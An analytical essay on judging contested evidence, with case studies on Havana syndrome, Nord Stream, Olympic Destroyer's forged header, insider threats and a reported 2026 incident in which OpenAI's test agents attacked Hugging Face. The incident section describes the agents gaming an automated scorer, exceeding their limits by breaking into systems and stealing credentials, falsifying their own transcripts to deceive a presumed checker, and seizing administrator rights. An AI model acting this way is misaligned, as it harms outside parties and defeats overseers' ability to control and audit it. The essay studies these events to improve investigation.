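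The same analysts gave a probability for each tribe. The four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but their total averaged 154 per cent in the untrained group and 177 per cent in the trained one. The trained analysts were much better at rating which facts were useful, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate.

Adjusting and averaging the analysts' probabilities improved accuracy more than training did. The original probabilities were wrong by 23 percentage points on average. Adjusting each person's figures to add up to 100 per cent reduced the error to 15 points, and averaging all 50 people's adjusted figures reduced it to 9. Groups of two or three achieved most of the gain from averaging. Part of that gain arose because averaging pulls extreme figures towards the middle, which reduced the error of randomly generated figures too. But averaging the analysts'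 figures also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random figures did not. A company weighing an accusation could use this method with little effort by having three investigators write down their probabilities before they confer.

Later experiments have not supported Heuer's method either. In one, more than 200 people judged six cases in which the reliability of the sources varied, and those using the method did no better than those using none. In another, 191 law students assessed a criminal suspect. Training in the method did not change how likely they thought he was to be guilty, and only about a third of those trained reported using its table.

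Researchers also tested whether 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets relied solely on supporting evidence, the fault Heuer wanted to correct. Only 19 per cent did, while two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides without being told to. When the researchers changed how credible the evidence was, nearly all of those who weighed both sides changed their answer accordingly. Only a third of those who counted just the evidence against each explanation did so, though that group had only nine people.

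Heuer's defenders can reply that he says the method guarantees an appropriate process, not a correct answer. He says it also leaves an audit trail, so that people who disagree can find the exact cell of the table they disagree about, and he recommends it particularly for controversial questions. Dhami and colleagues found little evidence that the method improves work in groups, and an audit trail is less useful when the conclusion doesn't follow from it, as happened with nine of their 25 trained analysts. But they could identify those nine because the analysts had written down their reasoning. That is a good argument for using the table as a record that outsiders can check, even if it doesn't make the analyst more accurate.

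### Havana syndrome

In late 2016, American diplomats in Havana began to report vertigo, severe headaches and other symptoms resembling those of a head injury. Canadian diplomats there soon reported similar problems. In the advocacy article *Ten Years After Havana*, Suarez (2026) puts the number of people affected worldwide at more than 1,500. Many of the patients believe Russia attacked them with a weapon that emits pulses of energy. Russia denies this.

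Asking only whether a foreign state was responsible hides the possibility that one could have attacked a few people while ordinary causes explained the other cases. The table therefore separates the possible explanations. A plus means the evidence fits the explanation, a minus means it counts against it, and a zero means it makes little difference.

| Evidence | Attacks caused most cases | Attacks caused a few cases | There were no attacks |
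|---|---|---|---|
| Patients had headaches, dizziness and nausea | + | + | + |
| Some suddenly felt pressure or heard a noise from one direction | + | + | − |
| Symptoms varied widely, and most cases appeared to have ordinary explanations | − | + | + |
| Brain scans of patients as a group showed no distinctive injury | − | + | + |
| American agencies could not link any case to a foreign adversary | − | 0 | + |
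| Russian military intelligence officers reportedly travelled near some incidents | + | + | 0 |

The headaches reported in Havana syndrome cases do not help distinguish an attack from other causes. The main evidence for an attack is the sudden pressure and noise, which a panel of experts advising the intelligence agencies judged in 2022 could plausibly be explained by pulsed radio energy. The noise is weaker evidence than the pressure because biologists who analysed a recording from Havana found that it matched the call of a local cricket.

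The travel records concern officers of the GRU's Unit 29155. Their value as evidence depends on how often these officers visit places where nobody falls ill, because spies and diplomats tend to be in the same cities. Location data could help establish how often that happens. *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies Hired to Investigate* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Anomaly 6, a phone-tracking firm, has joined a government task force on the illnesses.

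The scans come from a 2024 study by the US National Institutes of Health that compared 81 patients with 48 healthy people. An earlier study at the University of Pennsylvania had found differences in patients' brains. The NIH ended its research later in 2024 after some participants said they had been pressured to take part. Pressuring people to take part is a serious ethical failing, but it doesn't mean that anyone misread the scans. *Much Awaited Memo from Tulsi Gabbard, But No New IC Assessment* (lenbermd, 2026), a campaigner's newsletter, cites the writer's own reanalysis, which reports reduced connectivity in one brain network among patients with the most distinctive symptoms. Studying these patients separately makes sense if attacks caused only a few cases, but choosing a subgroup after seeing the results makes a chance finding more likely.

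"A few cases" has no minuses, "no attacks" has one and "most cases" has three, so Heuer's rule ranks "a few cases" first. This shows a weakness in the rule, because "a few cases" does well partly by predicting so little that almost nothing could contradict it. The count also leaves out how unlikely it was beforehand that a state would use an unknown weapon on diplomats. The table is good evidence against a worldwide campaign, but only the sudden symptoms and, more weakly, the travel records favour a few attacks over none.

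Heuer's warning about missing evidence explains much of the disagreement between American agencies. A campaign against hundreds of people over several years should have left some trace in intercepts or informants' reports, but a disciplined unit that carried out only a handful of attacks might have left none.

In March 2023, five of the seven US intelligence agencies that assessed the illnesses known as Havana syndrome judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible, with moderate or moderate-to-high confidence. The other two reviewed the same evidence and judged it "unlikely", with low confidence, because of gaps in US intelligence collection. William Burns, then CIA director, initially expected to find that Russia was behind the illnesses, but gradually changed his mind.

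By January 2025 the agencies had new reports on foreign weapons research. Five still thought it "very unlikely" that a foreign state had caused the illnesses. One now saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had used a new weapon to harm a small number of the people who reported symptoms. Another saw a roughly even chance that someone had developed such a weapon, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in these cases. Both of these agencies had low confidence in their judgments. The disagreement was partly about which question to answer, since an agency could consistently think it very unlikely that a foreign state had caused the illnesses in general and fairly likely that it had caused a few of them.

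Agreement between governments added less evidence than it seemed to. A 2024 Canadian report also ruled out a malicious foreign act. But Global News' *‘Havana syndrome’ report doubting foreign role was flawed* notes that the Canadian report cited the 2023 American assessment, although it also drew on its own task force and outside experts.

In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, withdrew both American assessments. Her office said that their authors had excluded relevant intelligence, suppressed alternative analysis and limited collection to protect a conclusion based on "absence of evidence", according to *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’* (Lillis, 2026). The heads of the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency had already told Congress that the 2025 assessment should be withdrawn.

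If the authors limited collection, the lack of evidence against Russia means much less, because a limited search could have missed it. But withdrawing a sceptical assessment is not evidence of an attack. The public also can't check Gabbard's accusations, since neither the excluded intelligence nor the agencies' full reasoning has been released. Publishing a redacted version of the agencies' tables would at least show which judgements she disputes.

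Gabbard's memo promised a corrected assessment without giving a date, and Suarez still described the matter as a mystery in December. The Pentagon has continued to look for countermeasures, which it can do without settling the cause. Butler (2026), in *Havana Syndrome hits the homefront*, reports at least six new cases at Walter Reed, a military hospital near Washington. That report is unconfirmed, and even if the illnesses are genuine, they would not show whether anyone caused them.

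### The Nord Stream explosions

Investigators of the Nord Stream explosions had physical evidence of a kind that nobody has produced for Havana. On 26 September 2022, blasts near the Danish island of Bornholm ruptured three of the four Nord Stream pipelines, which ran along the Baltic seabed from Russia to Germany. Many in the West suspected Russia, while Vladimir Putin blamed the United States and Britain, which both denied involvement.

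Swedish investigators recovered objects from the seabed and found traces of explosives on some of them. The prosecutor announced in November 2022 that this confirmed sabotage. He closed the case in February 2024 after concluding that Sweden lacked jurisdiction, and gave his material to the Germans. Danish police closed their own inquiry later that month. They also concluded that the explosions were deliberate, but saw insufficient grounds for a criminal case in Denmark.

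German investigators focused on the Andromeda, a sailing yacht that had left Rostock before the explosions. UNN's *Nord Stream case*, citing the Associated Press, reports that the suspects had hired it through intermediaries with forged documents. The investigators found traces of underwater explosives in samples from the yacht, according to DCNews' *Fost ofițer ucrainean, acuzat de aruncarea în aer a conductelor Nord Stream*, a Romanian summary of the BBC's coverage.

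The main rival account came from the American journalist Seymour Hersh in February 2023. Kurir's *OPTUŽEN UKRAJINAC* summarises his claim that US Navy divers planted the explosives in June 2022 with Norwegian help, on President Joe Biden's orders. The Pentagon denied this. Hersh's account of the operation depended on one unnamed source, whom readers would have to grade F because they know nothing about the person's record or access. The story was detailed, but someone inventing an operation can supply as much detail as a participant.

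Explosive residue on the seabed fits both Hersh's account and the German one. Residue on the yacht Andromeda favors the German account, because Hersh's divers did not need the yacht. Hersh later suggested that intelligence agencies had invented the yacht story as a cover. Someone could have planted the residue before the Germans searched the yacht in January 2023, almost four months after the explosions.

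An earlier piece of intelligence makes it less likely that the evidence was planted. The Washington Post reported in 2023, from leaked American documents, that a European service had warned the CIA in June 2022 of a Ukrainian plan to attack the pipelines. The plan was for six people to hire a boat under false names and dive to the seabed. If the leak is genuine, the warning came three months before the explosions, so nobody could have shaped it to fit the yacht. But the service may have heard about a plan that Ukraine later abandoned.

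The physical evidence on the Nord Stream explosions is much stronger on whether they were deliberate, and how they may have been carried out, than on who was responsible. Italian police arrested Serhii Kuznetsov, a former Ukrainian officer, in August 2025, and Italy extradited him that November. His trial opened in Hamburg on 14 October 2026. Kyiv Independent's *Germany puts Ukrainian on trial over Nord Stream sabotage* reports that prosecutors accuse him of commanding the yacht and leading six others in an attack on civilian infrastructure, which they treat as a war crime. Vzglyad (2026), a Russian newspaper relaying the Guardian, lists the alleged crew as four divers, an explosives specialist and a skipper. They allegedly used at least four charges of up to 27 kilograms each. Four charges of that size would weigh little more than 100 kilograms, which a yacht could easily carry.

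Kuznetsov denies taking part and says he was serving in Ukraine at the time. His lawyers call the evidence circumstantial and argue that he can't have a fair trial because military secrecy prevents him from speaking freely. Babel's *Підрив «Північних потоків». Прокуратура хотіла взяти в українця Сергія Кузнєцова зразки ДНК* reports one lawyer's claim that prosecutors said they had DNA evidence when seeking his extradition, then asked a German judge for permission to take a sample. The judge refused. Investigators could have DNA from the yacht and still need a sample from Kuznetsov to compare it with, so the request doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier claim. A match would be better evidence that he had been aboard than anonymous accounts, though it wouldn't by itself establish when he was there.

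Courts have disagreed about a second suspect, Volodymyr Zhuravlov, who also denies involvement. In October 2025 a Polish court refused to extradite him, partly because it thought Germany had supplied too little evidence and partly because it regarded the attack as part of Ukraine's defensive war. Croatian police arrested him in August 2026, and he is contesting extradition.

The least certain question is who gave the order. German prosecutors say that Ukrainian state agencies did, which President Volodymyr Zelensky denies. Vzglyad also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Zelensky approved the operation verbally. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, so its claim should be treated cautiously, like Hersh's. Residue on a yacht can't show who gave the order, and a spoken order may have left no record. The Hamburg court has scheduled hearings into February 2027 and could decide whether Kuznetsov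 took part without resolving who authorised the attack.

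## Can the records be trusted when the company or the attacker controls them?

Hersh's theory that somebody planted the evidence on the Andromeda is hard to test, because explosive residue looks the same whoever put it there. Forged digital records are sometimes easier to expose, because the forger may leave other data in place that contradicts them. In 2018 analysts used such a contradiction to prove that hackers had planted a clue pointing to North Korea.

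### The forged header in Olympic Destroyer

When the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018, malware now known as Olympic Destroyer attacked the organisers' network and wiped files. According to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*, the malware also hit an IT company in France, a ski resort software supplier, and two hotels.

The early clues conflicted, and SecurityWeek reported technical links to North Korea, Russia and China. The most impressive clue pointed to Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Microsoft's tools for building Windows programs add a hidden record, called a Rich header, that lists which tools made the program's parts and how many parts each tool made. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in an earlier Lazarus program. Unrelated programmers would almost never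 produce the same header by chance, but anyone who has a Lazarus program can copy its header. The strength of the match as evidence therefore depended on how unlikely forgery was.

Securelist, the research site of the security firm Kaspersky, reports that the firm's analysts found the forgery by comparing the header with the rest of the file. The header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolkit from the 1990s. But the file referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that toolkit came out, and it contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. When the analysts rebuilt a nearly identical program with the 2010 version, they got a completely different header, which meant that somebody had copied the Lazarus header into the file.

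The analysts also found another version of the wiper, which someone in France had uploaded to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. It had a genuine header and lacked the original's 60-minute delay before shutting the computer down. According to the file's timestamp, the attackers built it about 100 minutes after they hit the hotels, so Kaspersky thinks they were in a hurry and forgot to add the forgery. Attackers can fake timestamps too, so this part of the account is less certain than the mismatch.

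Kaspersky's two accounts of its reasoning don't quite agree. In its technical analysis, Kaspersky says the match seemed "too good to be true" and felt like a false flag from the beginning. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* says the researchers first provisionally concluded that Lazarus was responsible. They looked again after their work in South Korea turned up motives and methods that didn't fit the group. If the second account is right, the researchers avoided blaming the wrong country because the motive was implausible.

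Readers didn't have to trust Kaspersky, a Russian company, when it cleared North Korea, because it published identifiers for the files and anyone with copies could repeat the comparison. Exposing the forgery did not reveal who was responsible for it, and SBS reported that Vitaly Kamluk, one of the researchers, did not know who was behind the attack. Britain blamed Russia in October 2020, in a statement that CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* cites, and American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers on the same day. Russia denies responsibility, and none of the officers has stood trial.

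### How OpenAI found that the agents were its own

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI system had broken into its network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explained how the attack had worked but did not identify the model or who was running it. The company thought the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, had brought in outside forensic specialists and had reported the break-in to law enforcement.

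Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, so the evidence never left the company. If the safeguards had allowed the requests, Hugging Face might have sent the evidence to the company whose agents had attacked it.

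OpenAI gives its own account in a technical report published in August. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, its monitoring software flagged unusual account activity during a test of its models' hacking abilities, but at first nobody connected this with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an online storage account. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

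Hugging Face then reported that its own inquiry had found two more matches, the hostname (network name) of an internal OpenAI service and the same storage account. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility the next day.

The matching credentials were strong evidence because a credential is normally a long random string, so two inquiries won't find the same one by coincidence. But two intruders can steal the same credential or find it in the same place. OpenAI's agents had collected 14 Hugging Face users' credentials from a public page, where another hacker could also have found them. Credentials from deep inside Hugging Face's network would be much better evidence. Hugging Face had replaced the two matching credentials, but that alone doesn't show they were stolen, because it was replacing many credentials as a precaution. However, OpenAI says Hugging Face had detected an attacker taking these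 two.

The storage account belonged to a customer of a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents had entered it with a credential already exposed online and used it to store what they took. Both inquiries had led to this account, out of a vast number of such accounts. But OpenAI had found the credentials in that same account, so the account match and the credentials were not independent evidence. An unrelated intruder who used the account to attack Hugging Face could explain both pieces of evidence.

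The third match mattered so much because that intruder would have had no reason to leave behind the hostname of a service inside OpenAI. An attacker who knew the hostname could have planted it to frame OpenAI, as the makers of Olympic Destroyer framed Lazarus. But OpenAI had transcripts of its agents carrying out the attack, so a forger would also have had to fabricate those inside OpenAI's own systems.

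OpenAI's admission was also evidence, since a company gains little by falsely confessing to a break-in. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face would still have had the hostname and the storage account, but not the transcripts, and people might have suspected someone else. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company's model had been responsible, and predicts an international crisis. Several leading open-weight models are Chinese, so people could have blamed one without any evidence beyond Hugging Face's first announcement.

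### Which model was responsible?

OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. The research model's agents broke into Hugging Face first and did most of the damage there. One Sol agent repeated the break-in on a different machine, and two others copied or read rows from restricted datasets.

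This division suits OpenAI, because blaming a model it has since shut down is less damaging than blaming one it sells. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) supports it, finding that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and 5 per cent on Sol. The investigators relied on OpenAI's labels for which model had produced each transcript, but mislabelling hundreds of transcripts would have been a considerable fraud that employees could expose.

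The percentages don't show that Sol is safer, because comparing the two models would require knowing how many agents OpenAI had launched with each. If 5 per cent of all the agents in the tests ran on Sol, those agents were as likely to join the attack as the others.

Assigning responsibility to individual agents is even harder. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and later a way to extract data from the company's servers. Another repeated the method and posted it, and hundreds more then used it. A coordinating agent assigned tasks to other agents, which often passed work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work traceable to the coordinator.

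No human ordered the attack, but some agents gave others assignments, which the recipients may have treated as instructions. OpenAI had also trained its agents to collaborate in some circumstances. For a company trying to prevent another attack, examining that training is more useful than examining the conduct of any one agent. California's lawsuit also focuses on OpenAI's choices.

### The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research

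The three outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They were not paid, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, which were

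- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- how far they worked together
- whether the test itself had contributed to their behaviour.

OpenAI asked for the last question, and the answer was yes, partly because the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to break into in the required way, which leads agents to look for ways to cheat. The test is therefore partly to blame, although OpenAI chose to run it with the agents' usual safeguards reduced.

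OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general account of the inquiry's scope and terms. It also allowed only 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, out of more than 100 in the investigators' private version. The investigators state in the published report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from what the text notes. This gives readers some assurance, because the investigators could have withheld the statement if they disagreed, but readers still have to rely on their judgement of what was important.

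The investigators had no access to the research model, so they couldn't rerun it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it ruled out the experiments that METR recommends.

OpenAI's first selections of evidence were badly incomplete. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out what was missing, they drew 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of them to a transcript they had. OpenAI later traced six, then ran a larger test and estimated that the selection contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant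 activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of these, and their total was now about 1,300. They repeated the test with another 100 messages, and found the exact action that had produced 93 of them and a likely author for six more, leaving one untraced. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. Coverage was much better than with the first selection, but that conclusion is slightly too confident for a sample of 100, since one untraced message is compatible with about 5 per cent of all messages being untraced.

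The test worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. It is a good model for other inquiries because it works whether a company left transcripts out by accident or on purpose. But it could not find agents that never used the board, and OpenAI held both sets of records.

### Investigating with the suspect's help

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, each of which could run to millions of tokens (pieces of words). They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of findings.

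The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a deliberately bland description, and the AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how bad the behaviour was, because the other agents had approved it.

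The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they acknowledge they might not have noticed if it had. They checked what they could by hand, and say that doing the whole job without AI in the time available would have been impossible. They are probably right, but that is a reason to allow more time or use a different model as well as a reason to rely on Sol. A model from another developer could have analysed a random sample of the same transcripts. Even if it also made mistakes, its findings would have been useful because it would be less likely to make the same ones as Sol.

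### Falsified entries and a late copy

Another weakness of the transcripts was that agents had falsified at least 96 of the roughly 1,300, or about 7 per cent, so that the recorded result of an action was not the real one. The agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not set up any such check.

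The falsified entries the investigators found were all small experiments and easy to recognise, so they probably did little to distort the account of the attack. But the count of 96 is a minimum, because an earlier search for deception had missed all of these entries, and the later search missed at least one agent that the investigators knew had falsified its transcript. Better forgeries would also have been harder to find.

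The investigators found no partly successful attempts at tampering, and they argue that there would probably have been some if any agents had learned to tamper without leaving a trace. This is reasonable, because the agents usually shared their discoveries and improved on them in stages. The argument would be weaker if one agent had made a breakthrough late on and not shared it. The investigators also found many attempts to remove earlier entries from transcripts, but no evidence that any had succeeded by 13 July.

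The message board raised a more serious problem because agents could probably have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. They had gained administrator rights over the service that hosted the board and, by 19 July, over the wider system it ran on. The investigators thought tampering unlikely, because they had seen agents try and fail to delete messages and could see little reason for them to do so. But they had no transcripts from the days just before the copy, when the agents had the most power to alter the board.

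Running the tracing test in the other direction could reveal deletions. If a transcript shows an agent posting a message, the message should still be on the board, and a pattern of missing messages would suggest that somebody had removed them. The test would miss a deletion if the agent had also altered its own transcript, but a forger would have to change both records consistently.

Earlier evidence is also scarce. Agents had gained administrator rights over the service once before, on 26 June, and OpenAI switched to a fresh copy on 6 July. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the switch. OpenAI told the investigators that the switch had erased the earlier messages, but its technical report says that it preserved the old service's storage on 5 July. Both can be true if the messages disappeared from the working service but survived in the preserved storage, which an investigator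 with access to that storage could check.

### Were the agents stealing answers?

Hugging Face and the outside investigators also disagree about why the agents attacked. In a detailed timeline published in late July, which Schneier quotes, Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

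Hugging Face had good reasons to conclude that the agents were after the answers. The only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with this test or a related one. But the datasets might also have contained clues about the scoring, so taking them fits both explanations about equally well.

METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that most of the agents' effort went into convincing the scorer that they had obtained the answers legitimately. The order of events supports the investigators' account. Within hours of finding one another on the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task and confirmed that the method worked. The attack on Hugging Face came two days later, when the agents no longer needed to steal the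 answers.

The investigators could also read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only their actions. An agent that believed a scorer would read its transcript might have disguised its reasoning too. But the investigators found that the agents showed little interest in doing that and wrote openly about cheating, which suggests they were not censoring themselves. A search for cases where agents deceived humans found only a few, mostly misleading descriptions of malicious code. Another search found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

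The investigators' account is therefore better supported, though it covers only the most common motive. The seven hundred agents may not all have had the same motive, and many joined partly to help the others. The technical report describes the agents more loosely as trying to solve their tasks, which fits both accounts.

The disagreement affects what OpenAI should fix. If the agents were trying to get the answers, storing them more securely would remove much of the incentive. If the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, they would still have had a reason to attack its software and falsify their own transcripts. Developers who use an automated scorer to check transcripts for cheating may give their agents another reason to corrupt the records investigators will need.

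### Objections to the scope

Critics welcomed the inquiry but called it too small and too narrow. They objected that OpenAI had chosen the dates, which excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's systems on 19 July. The seven questions also left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether there was a wider pattern of similar incidents, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's own proposal for investigating AI incidents includes all three.

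Some critics said the inquiry was not independent at all. OpenAI could remove material from the report and decide whether to invite the same people back after another incident. One critic said American air accident investigators have more access and editorial control.

OpenAI said the period began on 26 June because a model first gained administrator rights over the service that day, and ended on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. Hugging Face says it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts are consistent with this. These dates are sensible limits for an inquiry into the attack itself, but poor ones for finding out whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

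OpenAI's own report shows why the earlier period deserves attention. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff linked the activity to agents using the service as a message board and decided that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, others found that agents had taken control of the service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its tests on 7 July, a day before the agents began the activity that led to the attack. OpenAI concedes in the report that it could have responded faster to some early signals. The outside investigators' remit did not cover these decisions.

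This limits the value of OpenAI's confession. The company still had an interest in how far back the story went and how foreseeable the attack appeared, and its choice of dates affected both.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that METR needs good relationships with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage other developers from letting investigators in. These concerns influenced their decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also credited OpenAI with inviting them back twice and supplying more data when they asked. Supplying the data is some evidence of good faith, because the extra transcripts allowed them to show how incomplete the original selection was, and a company attempting a cover-up would be unlikely to help with that. Their worry about access would matter much less if the law required companies to admit investigators.

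### Making records harder to dispute

Hugging Face's log of the attack is valuable because OpenAI never controlled it. While fighting off the agents, Hugging Face recovered the agents' records from an outside machine they had used as a base. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions and matched them with records from its own platform. The agents had controlled the outside machine and reached deep into Hugging Face's network, so they might have altered either set of records. But to fool Hugging Face, they would have had to alter both sets consistently.

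The published accounts are less independent than the logs. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, so the timeline and OpenAI's report may agree partly because they share a source. But Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 actions before either company knew of the connection, so nothing OpenAI said later could have influenced those records.

Investigators could use that log for a more demanding version of the tracing test. They would draw a random sample of actions from Hugging Face's copy and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. OpenAI could not know in advance which actions they would choose. If nearly all of them were there, outsiders would have good reason to think the transcripts were complete for the attack, and any missing actions would show investigators where to look next.

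How soon someone copies a record also matters. A copy of the message board from 13 July would have been more reliable than the one from 20 July. Automatic hourly copies, stored on a system the agents couldn't reach, would have been better still, because comparing them would have revealed any deletions. The engineers who run a system shouldn't control the only copy of its logs, because one of them may be the suspect.

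A company can let others detect later changes to its records without revealing their contents. Software can calculate a hash of a file, a short string that will almost certainly be different if anyone changes even one character. If the company gives the hash to a regulator on the day the file is created, an investigator can later recalculate it and confirm that the file is unchanged. A hash can't show whether a record was true to begin with, so it would not have exposed the 96 falsified transcripts, whose entries were already false when the system recorded them.

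Investigators need data from another source to test whether a record was accurate when it was made. OpenAI's transcripts lacked exact times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues found moments when an agent had seen the real time, such as by checking a clock, and estimated the times in between. When they hid known times and tried to predict them, the typical error was about 12 seconds, although the worst was around nine hours. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and these closely matched the estimates. Organization 1 and the company hosting the outside machine may have their own records of when the agents connected, which would be a better check because they don't come from OpenAI.

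Outside records cover only what crossed the company's boundary. Hugging Face could record the agents' attack on its servers, but not the tens of thousands of messages the agents exchanged inside OpenAI. If an employee or an agent sabotages a model without leaving the company's network, there may be no outside record, and investigators will depend on copies that the company made before anyone was under suspicion.

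## Can an insider be picked out by access, behaviour and motive?

When the records are missing or in doubt, investigators ask who could have reached the system, who had been behaving oddly and who had a reason to do harm. They can start the same day, without the suspect's cooperation, and research on known insiders gives some support for asking these questions.

### What known saboteurs had in common

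The best-known study is *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), by the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. It examined 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which someone used inside access or knowledge to sabotage an organisation or harm a person in it. The researchers used court records, case files and interviews to trace each incident back from the damage to when the culprit first thought of causing it.

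Some 85 per cent of the culprits held a grievance about work, and 84 per cent acted at least partly out of revenge. In 92 per cent of cases a particular event or series of events prompted them to act, most often losing their job. Four in five had already worried somebody by arriving late, arguing with colleagues or doing poor work. In nearly a third of cases another person, usually a colleague, knew something about the plan.

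Fifty-nine per cent of the culprits in Keeney and colleagues' study had already left the organisation, and only 43 per cent still had permission to use its systems. The study counts former staff as insiders. In about a quarter of cases, the employer had forgotten to cut off the culprit's access. Shared passwords were another way in, and of the 26 organisations with information on this, 65 per cent had not changed theirs when the person left.

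A system administrator at a defence manufacturer moved the company's critical software onto a single server and bullied a colleague into giving him the only backup tapes. After the company dismissed him for abusing his co-workers, a program he had hidden on the server deleted the software. The damage exceeded $10 million, and about 80 people lost their jobs. An investigator who first asked which technical staff had recently left on bad terms would have identified him as a suspect almost immediately.

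### The critical path

A single grievance is common, so some researchers look for a sequence of signs. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), describe four elements that tend to accumulate in roughly this order:

- personal predispositions, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules or contacts with an adversary
- stress at work, at home or over money
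- behaviour that worries colleagues, such as security violations
- a poor response from the organisation, which may ignore the problem or make it worse.

The fourth element includes what managers do, which makes the model more than a list of suspicious traits. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' messages and hacked the company several years later. He said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. An investigator who confronts an innocent but troubled employee could therefore help turn that employee into a threat.

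The model fits many famous cases. Chelsea Manning, the army analyst who gave classified files to WikiLeaks in 2010, had a difficult childhood, trouble in the army and a reprimand for posting a video of a secure facility. Her supervisor had recommended discharging her, but the army kept her on and let her keep her access. Shaw and Sellers suggest that investigators could give people points for each element and use the totals to decide where to look first.

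They acknowledge that only a small minority of people with these predispositions ever act, and that the ability to predict who will is "not well established". Their claim that dismissed employees committed more than 80 per cent of sabotage against critical information systems is doubtful, because in Keeney and colleagues' figures, employees who had been fired or laid off account for only about a third of the culprits.

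Some of the signs are also very broad. Shaw and Sellers include emigration from places associated with an adversary, and travel to them, even on official business. Many researchers at AI developers were born or educated in China, so a company that treated emigration as a sign would start with a long list of people who were on it only because they had moved to another country.

### Who is missing from the study

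Keeney and colleagues studied only saboteurs, with no comparison group of innocent staff in similar jobs. They can therefore estimate what share of saboteurs hold a grievance (0.85), but not what share of people with a grievance are saboteurs. Nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio without a comparison group. If a fifth of innocent employees held a grievance (an invented figure), the ratio would be 0.85 divided by 0.20, or 4.25. After a round of layoffs, three-fifths of innocent employees might hold one, and the ratio would be only about 1.4.

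Simpler traits also do little to distinguish culprits from their innocent colleagues. Ninety-six per cent of the culprits were men, but 86 per cent held technical jobs, in which most of their innocent colleagues were men too. The culprits' ages ranged from 17 to 60. Keeney and colleagues conclude that there is no demographic profile of a malicious insider.

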